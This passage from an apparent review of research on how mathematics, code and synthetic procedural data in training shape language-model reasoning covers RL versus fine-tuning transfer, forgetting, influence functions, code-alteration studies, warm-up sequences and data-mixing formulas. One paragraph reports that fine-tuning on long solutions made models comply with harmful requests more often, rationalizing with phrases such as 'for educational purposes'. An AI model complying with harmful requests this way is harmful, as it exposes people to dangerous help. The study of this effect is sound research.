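| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
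| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score. Supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well on the mathematics tests but lowered six of the other eight.

Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning or knowledge. Each HaluEval question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model mostly failed to answer in a format that could be graded. The base model's 10.7% on multiple-choice planning questions seems to have the same cause, so the gain after fine-tuning may largely reflect better formatting.

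The planning test also dominates the index, which is unstable when mathematics improves only a little, so the raw scores are a better guide. Applying the formula to the published scores gives an index for other reasoning of about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for supervised fine-tuning (the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6). Without the planning test, the figures are about 15 and −1. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, averaged 45.2% on other reasoning, against 45.3% for the supervised model in the table, but its index is 741.5 because its mathematics score rose so little.

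The team also looked at how training changed the models' choice of words. One prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply, while supervised fine-tuning changed 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Maybe". Training on long solutions had apparently led the model to deliberate even on a task that didn't need it.

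*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with problems from the same collection. Reinforcement learning again improved Qwen3-14B-Base outside mathematics, by 5.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.9 on GPQA-Diamond. It also raised the planning score from 54.3% to 66.1%, a much smaller gain than before because this time the untrained model could already answer the questions. But the model's scores fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on instruction following and from 30.9% to 22.7% on using software tools. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained on the same problems, got slightly worse at planning and GPQA-Diamond and better at using tools.

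Supervised fine-tuning did more damage than reinforcement learning in both models, but here too the scores exaggerate the damage. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.0% on one set of science questions but 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a much harder science test, so it is very unlikely to have lost its knowledge of science. The repeat supports the finding that reinforcement learning disturbs other abilities less, but not the broader claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics reliably improves a model at everything else. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning disturbs other abilities less, with only limited gains outside mathematics.

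### When supervised fine-tuning transfers

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, they too found little transfer and some losses. When they trained for eight passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting point. Answers became much longer early on and shortened again as the scores recovered.

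According to their published settings, Huan and colleagues trained for roughly 140 parameter updates, while Ren and colleagues trained for 640. Repeating examples mattered as well as the number of updates. With 640 updates and the same batch size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 examples.

The team then compared four sets of training data. Three used the same mathematics problems, with different solutions:

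- long solutions by a language model, including its exploration, dead ends and checks
- the same solutions with the exploration removed, leaving only the final steps and answer
- short solutions written by people, of mixed quality

The fourth set came from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 24 from 3, 5 and 9 with 3 × 5 + 9. A language model wrote long solutions for these problems too.

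| Test | Base model | Long solutions | Exploration removed | Short human solutions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 74.8 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 61.3 |

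Fine-tuning on the same problems raised LiveCodeBench by 17.6 points with one set of solutions and lowered it by 17.1 with another, so the subject of the data cannot determine whether fine-tuning transfers. Training on Countdown, a game that involves only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, nearly tripled the AIME score and added 8.9 points on graduate-level science. The model cannot have learned competition mathematics or chemistry from the game. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned procedures such as backtracking and checking, which it could apply to what it had already learned.

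Fine-tuning on long solutions to programming problems also raised the AIME score, to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for mathematics. This is some of the strongest evidence of transfer between code and mathematics, but the training data consisted of written-out reasoning about code, which is very different from the source files in most pretraining corpora.

Transfer also depended on the model. With the same data and training, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics. InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that started out weaker, gained less than a point on MATH from Countdown. Small models may copy the length of the solutions without learning to use the steps, which is another reason to be cautious about the small pretraining experiments.

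Training on the long solutions also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Phrases that rationalized compliance, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of their responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the solutions without exploration and 6.3% for the base model. Both sets of solutions covered the same problems, so the mathematics itself is unlikely to be the cause.

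Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, found no such transfer between mathematics and code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 100 billion tokens of long solutions in one subject, and the models then did poorly in the other. Ren and colleagues used at most about 2.7 billion tokens, counting repetitions. Training on at least 37 times as many tokens from one subject may have overwritten other abilities, which would reconcile the two results.

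Hassid and colleagues also trained models from random parameters, without pretraining. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematical solutions scored 79.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 92.5% for one with normal pretraining. Fine-tuning on this scale can evidently teach the mathematics itself, so a high score after such fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the pretraining mixture contributed.

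### Reinforcement learning in other subjects

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Domains Interact* that training on mathematics helped with logic less than training on logic helped with mathematics. This suggests that training on mathematics does not improve reasoning in general. They applied reinforcement learning to four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, training each on 5,000 problems from a different subject. The logic problems involve people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 other types of task. The table gives gains in percentage points.

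| Trained on | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the four subjects raised mathematics scores by at least 18 points, and training on mathematics raised them only 1.5 points more than training on logic did. Scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly from training on data from the same subject. For science questions, mathematics was the least useful subject to train on.

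Part of the general rise probably comes from learning to finish an answer and present it correctly. The GPQA scores started at 8 to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model trained on mathematics reached only 19.6%. The gains from logic training also look more specific in the table than they are, because the logic test uses the same kind of puzzle as the training data, whereas the mathematics test and training problems come from different collections. A model that learns one reliable method for solving puzzles about liars and truth-tellers can reach 98% without becoming better at logic in general.

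Cheng, Hao and colleagues had earlier found the same asymmetry with more subjects and larger models. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six kinds of problem. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other subjects, while logic, questions about tables and predicting what a program does needed training data of their own kind. Transfer was also weaker on hard tests such as AIME than on easy ones. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less, compared with 39.4% for a model trained on all six kinds of problem.

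Both teams suspect that pretraining explains the pattern. They think Qwen models see so much mathematics in pretraining that practice on almost any reasoning task brings out their mathematical skill, while they see few logic puzzles. Neither team varied the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) supports it with a controlled experiment, in which reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new context only if about 1% or more of the pretraining data came from that context.

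The order of training mattered too. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 25.4% in science, compared with 38.3% after science alone. Mixing mathematics, science and logic from the start gave scores of 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, both higher than after training on that subject alone, but lowered the mathematics score by about two points.

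### A small example of forgetting

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) shows that narrow training can quickly damage a model and that a small amount of other data can prevent this. Reynolds fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, an instruction-tuned model with 250 million parameters, on linear equations such as 24 = 1601c − 1605c. The test was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

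| Fine-tuning data | Equations solved | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Equations only | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15 equations to 1 inference example | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7 to 1 | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1 to 1 | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| Inference only | 1.6% | 86.9% |

With equations alone, inference accuracy fell below 40% within the first 1,000 updates and ended at 16.5%. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so the model had probably stopped producing valid labels in many cases. At a ratio of 15 to 1, the model kept its inference accuracy and solved almost as many equations as it did with equations alone.

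The result is limited in scope because the added examples came from the same task as the test, and Reynolds did not test whether they also protected other abilities. Even at 15 to 1, the model trained on about 26,000 inference examples for each pass through the equations, which explains why it ended above its starting score. Reynolds also ran each mixture only once, and the model solved only 12% of simple equations, so it had not specialized much in mathematics.

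Evidence from general text strengthens the case for mixing. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text from specialized domains and found that drawing 1% of the training data from the pretraining set was enough to stop the models from forgetting that set.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

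The drops in performance on other tasks in these experiments are a poor guide to how much adding mathematics to pretraining data would hurt those tasks. A model fine-tuned only on equations gets no further training on anything else, while a pretraining mixture with 10% mathematics still consists mostly of other text.

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematics problems with ordinary solutions often made models worse at other kinds of reasoning, but continued pretraining on raw mathematical text improved performance on six of eight general reasoning tasks. The fine-tuning result alone is therefore not a good reason to remove mathematics from pretraining data.

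The gains also do not carry over easily. Training on Countdown helped a strong model that already knew a lot of mathematics, science and programming, and the benefit seems to have come from the long solutions. This is a reason to include worked reasoning somewhere in training, but not to replace web pages with research papers or source code, which rarely show anyone trying an approach and giving it up.

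If later training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, as the reinforcement learning results suggest, a developer who wants good reasoning about tables or logic should include some of that material in pretraining, and more mathematics will not replace it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends mixing in reasoning examples early in pretraining, because a short stage of fine-tuning cannot add a missing skill.

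These studies don't show how large the share of mathematics in pretraining data should be. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain models with different shares and then fine-tune them all in the same way. Akter and colleagues nearly did this, but they varied only the solved problems.

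## Studies of why code and mathematics might help

If researchers knew which property of code or mathematics improves a model, developers could add more of that property and less of everything else. Four explanations are plausible, and each makes predictions that an experiment can check:

- **Explicit procedure.** Programs and worked solutions spell out every step of a method. If this is what helps, a document that shows a method should help with every problem that uses the method, whatever the numbers. A clear description in English should help about as much as a program.
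- **Strict structure.** Code follows a rigid syntax and layout. If the model benefits from this, scrambling the structure of code should do more harm than changing its names or comments.
- **Long-range dependence.** A variable defined at the top of a file may reappear hundreds of lines later, so predicting code requires looking far back. If this matters, meaningless sequences with similar distant links should also help, mainly on tasks where the answer depends on something much earlier in the text.
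- **Cleaner text.** Working code and checked mathematics contain fewer errors than the average web page. If that is the reason, carefully edited prose should help just as much, and adding errors to the code should remove the benefit.

Ordinary code has all four properties, so comparing models trained with and without it cannot separate them.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

The surest way to measure what a model learned from one document would be to retrain the model without it, which nobody can afford to do for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result instead. It approximates how much the probability of a given answer would change if the document had counted for slightly more in training:

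influence ≈ −g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g(document) measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the penalty on the document, and g(answer) does the same for the log-probability of the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the total penalty rises when the parameters move in each direction. Extra weight on a document moves the parameters towards predicting it better. The document's influence on the answer is positive if this movement makes the answer more probable, and negative if it makes the answer less probable.

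*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were easy and involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

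Documents that influenced the working on one slope question tended to have a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. The researchers found this pattern in three of the four combinations of model and task. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next, and the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although the sample contained many of the intermediate results.

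The influential documents often showed the method instead. A document containing a formula or program for calculating a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One contained a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points.

This is good evidence that the models had learned a method rather than looking up answers. It is much weaker evidence of a general reasoning skill, because influence scores mostly did not correlate between different types of reasoning question, so a document that helped with slopes did not reliably help with equations.

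Ruis and colleagues also found far more code among the influential documents than its share of the sample would predict. Stack Exchange supplied about ten times the expected number, and other code sources about twice. But they found similar patterns at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the correct working less probable. Code therefore strongly affected these answers in both directions, and the rankings do not show that it helped on balance. Stack Exchange pages also usually contain explanation as well as code, so the result for that source does not isolate the effect of code.

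The estimates have several other limits:

- The sample covers a small part of the training data, so it could miss rare documents that matter a great deal. The researchers consider this unlikely, since the sample contained many intermediate results that had little influence.
- The calculation covers only some of the parameters and treats the attention layers as fixed.
- It ignores the fine-tuning data, although the fine-tuned models wrote the answers.
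- It measures the probability of an answer, which is only a proxy for accuracy. In a separate check, removing the most influential fine-tuning examples and retraining lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random ones.

An influence score also describes the effect of slightly changing the weight of one document, not of replacing all the code in a mixture. The finding that code is influential is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models trained without pure code did better at mathematics.

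### Damaging code on purpose

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* tested the properties of code more directly by altering it and training models on the result. The study collected 120,000 programming requests with answers in ten programming languages, and a parallel set of 120,000 ordinary requests with answers in prose. It then altered the code answers in different ways and fine-tuned models from five families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on each version, in 3,331 experiments.

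The comparison between code and prose covered four models: the original and versions fine-tuned on code, on prose, and on an equal mix of the two. One of the two versions trained on code came first on 64% of the natural-language tasks and 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding. If all four models were equally good, one of those two would come first half the time. If every kind of fine-tuning improved the original equally, one of them would come first about two-thirds of the time, so the 64% result is little evidence that code helps with ordinary language. The code and prose training sets also cover different requests, so they differ in subject as well as format.

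The altered versions make a better experiment because they all start from the same programs. The table shows part of a short program as it appears in some of these versions. The program removes vowels from a word and puts a dot before each consonant.

| Version | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | if char not in vowels: | nothing |
| Names replaced | if var_4 not in var_2: | meaning |
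| Keywords replaced with nonsense | garply i not in baz | meaning |
| Pseudocode | IF not vowel THEN append | structure |
| Flowchart | [Read char] → {Vowel?} → [Append] | structure |
| English steps | Append a dot before consonants | structure |

Other versions removed all the spaces and line breaks, shuffled the comments, or replaced them with nonsense about astrology and imaginary bugs.

Changes to structure lowered scores more than changes to meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. This seems to support the explanation based on strict structure, but the structural changes included rewriting code as pseudocode or flowcharts, neither of which follows the syntax of a programming language. When tested separately, these two formats often matched or beat real code on everything except writing programs. Most of the drop in scores must have come from other structural changes, such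 as removing the spaces or rewriting the program as a numbered list of English steps.

The English lists generally did worst of all the formats, even though they describe the same steps in the same order as the program. This is a problem for the explanation based on explicit procedure. Flowcharts may work better because they keep loops and branches visible, while a list puts them inside sentences. If so, the useful property may be a procedure with a visible outline, which would also fit the gains that Zhao and colleagues got from "cognitive scaffolds", mathematical texts laid out like code.

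Models trained on code with misleading comments or unreadable names often performed about as well as models trained on code with milder changes, which is evidence against the idea that code helps because it is cleaner text. Incorrect comments could still do more harm in pretraining, when a model has not yet learned how code works.

Like other fine-tuning experiments, this one cannot show what code contributed during pretraining. The programming scores have a further weakness because GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the code answers used in training and also graded the finished models' programs. A model did the grading because the small models often wrote code that would not run.

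### Sequences without meaning

Abstract sequences allow a cleaner test because they contain no facts, prose or comments. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on such sequences before training them on ordinary data. They generated the sequences with simple rules, such as sorting a list, removing repeated symbols or matching brackets.

In the bracket sequence ( [ { } ] ), the first three symbols don't determine whether another bracket will open next. But if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be }, because { is the most recent bracket still open. The next closing bracket must then be ], followed by ). The last symbol depends on one five places earlier, and in longer sequences the gap can be much larger. To predict these sequences well, a model has to ignore the pairs that have already closed and identify the most recent bracket still open.

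The researchers first tested very small models on finding one item in a list of 30 pairs. Training the models beforehand on sequences of nested brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within those sequences, so it came from the symbols' order, not their frequency.

They then trained larger models on a warm-up of up to 20 million tokens of abstract sequences, followed by ordinary data (web text, documented code or generated mathematics problems). The table shows what share of the ordinary data a model with the warm-up needed to match a model without it.

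| Ordinary data | Tokens without warm-up | Share needed after warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 55% |
| Documented code | 1 billion | 67% |
| Generated mathematics | 1.6 billion | 86% |

About 2 million abstract tokens were enough to produce the savings on web text and code, and about 10 million for mathematics. Larger amounts did not always help more. The gains continued in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and with up to 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary data. These savings concern text prediction rather than reasoning, though Jiang and colleagues also report gains on several programming and common-sense tests.

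### Where the effect is stored

In each layer of these models, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, tested which of these two parts was responsible for the benefit. They copied only the attention weights or only the MLP weights from a warmed-up model into a new one, gave the other part random weights, and trained the new model on a task.

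After a warm-up on copying sequences, transferring the whole model gave 18.8% accuracy on the list-search task, while transferring only the attention weights gave 99.0%. The MLPs had apparently learned something specific to copying that interfered with list search. But for adding numbers written backwards, the MLP weights mattered more. The researchers also combined the attention weights from one warm-up with the MLP weights from another and got a model that did well on four tasks.

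In later experiments by Jiang and colleagues, attention weights were more useful than MLP weights for Java code without comments, MLP weights were more useful for ordinary language, and documented code and mathematics generally benefited from both. The Java result fits the explanation based on long-range dependence, since attention retrieves information from earlier tokens, but the result for ordinary language fits it badly, because an MLP cannot itself retrieve that information.

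A warm-up may help with language partly by giving the weights a better range of starting values, which has nothing to do with reasoning. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the warmed-up weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any pattern they formed. This removed most of the benefit for list search and addition, but some of the benefit for language modelling remained.

### When the warm-up does not help

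Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tried to reproduce a result from Hu and colleagues, who had reported that a warm-up on brackets saved 33% of the training tokens in English. That figure came from a single run of a 1-billion-parameter model. Riazhskykh and her co-authors tested every combination of six European languages, three model sizes, two tokenizers and four kinds of bracket sequence, each from three random starting points.

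The results often depended on the starting point. For one small model trained on Czech, the same warm-up saved 19% of the tokens in one run and 1% in another, but the third run needed 11% more. The table shows the number of each outcome for the smallest models, across 24 combinations of language and bracket type for each tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
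|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If the warm-up had no effect and each run were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, about three combinations in each row would show a gain in all three runs by chance. The Llama tokenizer's count is well above three, so the warm-up probably helps in some settings. The benefit was most reliable in English, the language of the original study. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits a number such as 209 into three digits. This makes matching pairs harder to recognize, which may be why the Gemma tokenizer does worse.

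Riazhskykh and colleagues tested only bracket sequences, so their results do not directly contradict the gains that Jiang and colleagues got from sorting and removing repeats. They also trained their models on only 655 million tokens of ordinary text. Their results do show that a single run is not enough evidence for a method like this.

### Larger models and the search for an earlier symbol

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested warm-ups on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. They used four mixtures of ordinary data, three of which contained code and mathematics. As a control, they also warmed up models on ordinary text to test whether the extra training steps help by themselves. The table compares 3-billion-parameter models with and without warm-up, giving the changes averaged over the four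 mixtures. The last column shows the change in loss when a model has to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Warm-up | General tests (points) | Loss on repeating a list |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved brackets | +1.3 | −0.06 |
| Brackets with markers for each pair | +0.9 | −0.04 |
| Grid of cells that changes by a fixed rule | +1.2 | −0.08 |
| Removing repeated symbols | −7.2 | +0.59 |
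| Ordinary text | +0.2 | −0.02 |

The researchers suggest that the three helpful tasks all teach a model to find a specific earlier position. Removing repeats only requires a model to remember which symbols have already appeared. The researchers found no consistent improvement in grammar, which Hu and colleagues had used to explain the benefit.

This supports the explanation based on long-range dependence, but within individual runs, better retrieval alone does not predict how much a model will gain on general tests. On web text alone, the model with the bracket warm-up had its largest advantage on these tests, 1.6 points, after 100 billion tokens, even though it was then slightly worse than the untreated model at repeating the list. With the Olmo 3 mixture, the warm-up improved list repetition but did not change the general average.

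Removing repeated symbols was one of the most successful warm-ups for Jiang and colleagues but was very harmful for Yamaguchi and colleagues. This may be because Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 1 billion warm-up tokens, hundreds of times more than the 2 to 4 million that worked well in the earlier study. Jiang and colleagues also discarded the part of the model that represents individual symbols before training on ordinary text.

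Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used warm-up sequences closer to explicit reasoning. Each example gives some premises, the steps so far and a goal, and the model must produce the next valid step. For instance, it can derive "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". After this warm-up and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, a model with 254 million parameters averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% without a warm-up. A bracket warm-up gave 80.3%, and a mixture of sorting, merging and removing repeats gave 76.8%.

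Some evidence suggests that models learn more from step-by-step derivations than from brackets. However, the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up model reached 80%, which favors the warmed-up models over the baseline. The derivation and bracket models also predicted ordinary text equally well at the end.

### A small dose of school mathematics

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tested whether a very small amount of explicit reasoning makes a difference in normal pretraining. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, replacing 0.09% of the data with 500,000 generated word problems and their solutions. The problems chain quantities, such as the number of owls in an otter pool, and take up to ten steps to solve. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved. Guessing would score 4.3%.

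| Steps needed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the problems | 99.6 | 78.9 | 51.5 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Trained without them | 39.2 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The small dose made the model much better at solving this kind of problem. It even helped slightly with problems of 11 and 12 steps, longer than any in the training data, so the model had learned at least part of a general method.

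The model showed no sign of a wider benefit. On 10,000 questions from tests of common sense, science and general knowledge, it scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the version trained without the problems, a difference well within chance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mathematics, because the researchers ran nine other experiments in the same training run, which together altered another 1.7% of the data. However, a large general gain would probably still have been visible.

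Model size mattered a lot. With the same problems in the training data, a model with 179 million parameters did poorly even on the easiest ones, one with 546 million learned some of the method, and one with 2.7 billion did better than the main model. Several of the pretraining experiments on code used models with fewer than 500 million parameters, which may have been too small to learn much from the procedures in their data.

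### Which explanation fits best

The best-supported explanation is that code and mathematics contain explicit procedures, but the evidence supports only a narrow version of it. Seeing a method helps a model apply that method to new numbers. The influence scores and the word problems both show this, and neither shows that the benefit spreads to other kinds of problem. Ren and colleagues found broader transfer, but it came from fine-tuning on long written-out solutions.

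The warm-up experiments show that practice at finding earlier symbols can help a language model, but not that code helps for the same reason. If it did, a warm-up should help less when the training data already contains plenty of technical text. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in one mixture from 1.3% to 17%, and the benefit of the warm-up hardly changed, going from 1.9 to 2.0 points. When the mixture contained only code and mathematics, the benefit fell to 0.2 points. This could mean code teaches the same skill, but the tests are in ordinary English, and a model trained without any web text may be unable to use the skill on them.

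Strict syntax seems less important, given how well pseudocode and flowcharts worked. The idea that code helps because it is cleaner text remains largely untested in pretraining. A fair test would compare code with equally well-edited prose, and none of these experiments did so.

No one has demonstrated any of these explanations by changing the training data of a model at the scale of current commercial systems. Command R is a commercial model with 35 billion parameters, but the evidence from it consists of estimates on simple mathematics. The largest model pretrained with a changed recipe in these studies had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 75.5 billion tokens, about 1/300 as many as Reflection used for Beam. It gained an average of 0.6 points from the warm-up.

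## Predicting the best mixture from small training runs

A developer who accepts that mathematics and code help some abilities and harm others still has to choose how much of each to include. Nobody can do this by trial and error at full size, because seven kinds of data, with shares in steps of five percentage points, allow 230,230 mixtures, and each full pretraining run tests only one. Researchers therefore train many small models, called proxy models, on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results, and use it to choose the mixture for the large model. Some developers use a less formal method. *ZGCM-1*, for example, adjusted its mixture step by step, using a proxy with 0.3 billion parameters and separate measurements of knowledge, code and mathematics.

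### A formula for the loss

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed a formula that later methods have adopted. For a fixed model size and amount of training, the loss on new text from domain i is

L(i) = c(i) + k(i) × exp( t(i,1) × r(1) + t(i,2) × r(2) + … + t(i,M) × r(M) )

where r(j) is the share of domain j in the training data. The constant c(i) is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k(i) scales the rest. The coefficient t(i,j) measures how domain j affects domain i. If it is negative, adding more of domain j lowers the loss on domain i. If it is positive, adding more raises the loss.

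Ye and colleagues found this form by experiment. They trained small models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, web pages and books, fitted four candidate formulas to the results from 24 of them, and used the formulas to predict the results for the other eight. For code, the chosen formula was off by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the range. A formula with more coefficients did about as well, so the chosen one is a convenient description of the results rather than an explanation of how models learn.

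The coefficients give more detail than the leave-one-out comparisons in *MobileLLM-R1* because they estimate the effect of any change in share, not just complete removal. When the team fitted them to five broad groups of text, most groups had little effect on one another. One exception was symbolic data, which combines GitHub code and generated mathematics exercises and raised the loss on prose.

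### A worked example

The coefficients below are invented, with k set to 1 for every loss.

| Loss measured on | Effect of web text | Effect of code | Effect of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual text | −2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0 | −1 | −3 |

In a mixture of 60% web text, 20% code and 20% mathematics, the exponent for factual text is −2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −1.1, so the loss is exp(−1.1) = 0.33 above its minimum. Moving ten percentage points from web text to code raises this gap to 0.43 and lowers the gap for mathematics from 0.45 to 0.41.

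A developer who cared about only one of these losses would always get an extreme answer from the formula: 100% web text for factual text, or 100% mathematics for mathematics. Balanced mixtures are best only when several losses count. Suppose the developer minimizes a weighted average of the three:

| Target | Weights (factual, code, mathematics) | Best web share | Best code share | Best mathematics share |
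|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly knowledge | 60%, 20%, 20% | 67.5% | 21.2% | 11.3% |
| Mainly mathematics | 20%, 20%, 60% | 21.9% | 26.6% | 51.5% |

Changing the target moves the mathematics share by 40 points but the code share by only five. The code share depends more on the coefficient for code's effect on the mathematics loss, so a developer who misjudges it will choose a quite different amount of code. If that coefficient were 0 instead of −1, the best code shares for the two targets would be 12.5% and 17.3%, each about nine points lower.

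### DoReMi, RegMix and the cost of searching

An earlier method, *DoReMi* (2023), needs no target. It trains a small reference model, then trains a proxy model of the same size while adjusting the domain weights. A domain gains weight when the proxy's loss there is well above the reference model's. If the proxy's loss is 0.3 higher on code and 0.1 higher on web pages, code gains more weight. The final mixture uses the average weights from the proxy's training run. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out that these weights can swing widely, because the model usually trains on each text only once and the measured losses are noisy. DoReMi also favors data on which the model can still improve, whether or not that data helps with anything else.

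In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on random mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted a regression that predicts the loss on web pages from each domain's share, used it to score a large number of simulated mixtures, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The 512 runs together took about 2% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues instead trained models of four sizes on each of 20 mixtures and extrapolated the losses to a larger model and longer training. By their own formula, this took about five times the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model whose mixture they were optimizing, so their approach saves compute only when the final model is much larger.

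The RegMix team reports that domains interact in complex ways that often contradict common sense. For example, web pages had a stronger positive correlation with benchmark scores than Wikipedia, which developers usually consider higher quality. The team concludes that people should not choose mixtures by intuition. A linear regression, which ignores interactions, still ranked unseen mixtures fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual ranks at 1 billion parameters. A regression based on decision trees, which can represent interactions, reached 0.97. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same runs, also found that the domains' separate effects account for most of the ranking and that including interactions improves the predictions.

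The mixture mattered much more for some tests than others. Across 64 models with 1 billion parameters, HellaSwag scores ranged from 33.0% to 43.4%, while scores on SIQA, the test of social reasoning, ranged only from 32.4% to 33.9%. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, SIQA scores had the clearest positive correlation with code, but a gain on that test may be too small to matter.

The methods produce mixtures with very different shares of code. The public collection RedPajama contains 4.5% GitHub code by default, and Ye and colleagues' method raised this to 14.1%. DoReMi gave 6.5% when tuned on RedPajama, and 2.3% when Ye and colleagues adapted weights tuned on another collection, the Pile. This sixfold range is wider than the range across the developers' early pretraining mixtures that Yamaguchi and colleagues list, which contained between 6.1% and 12.0% code.

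### Whether rankings hold in larger models

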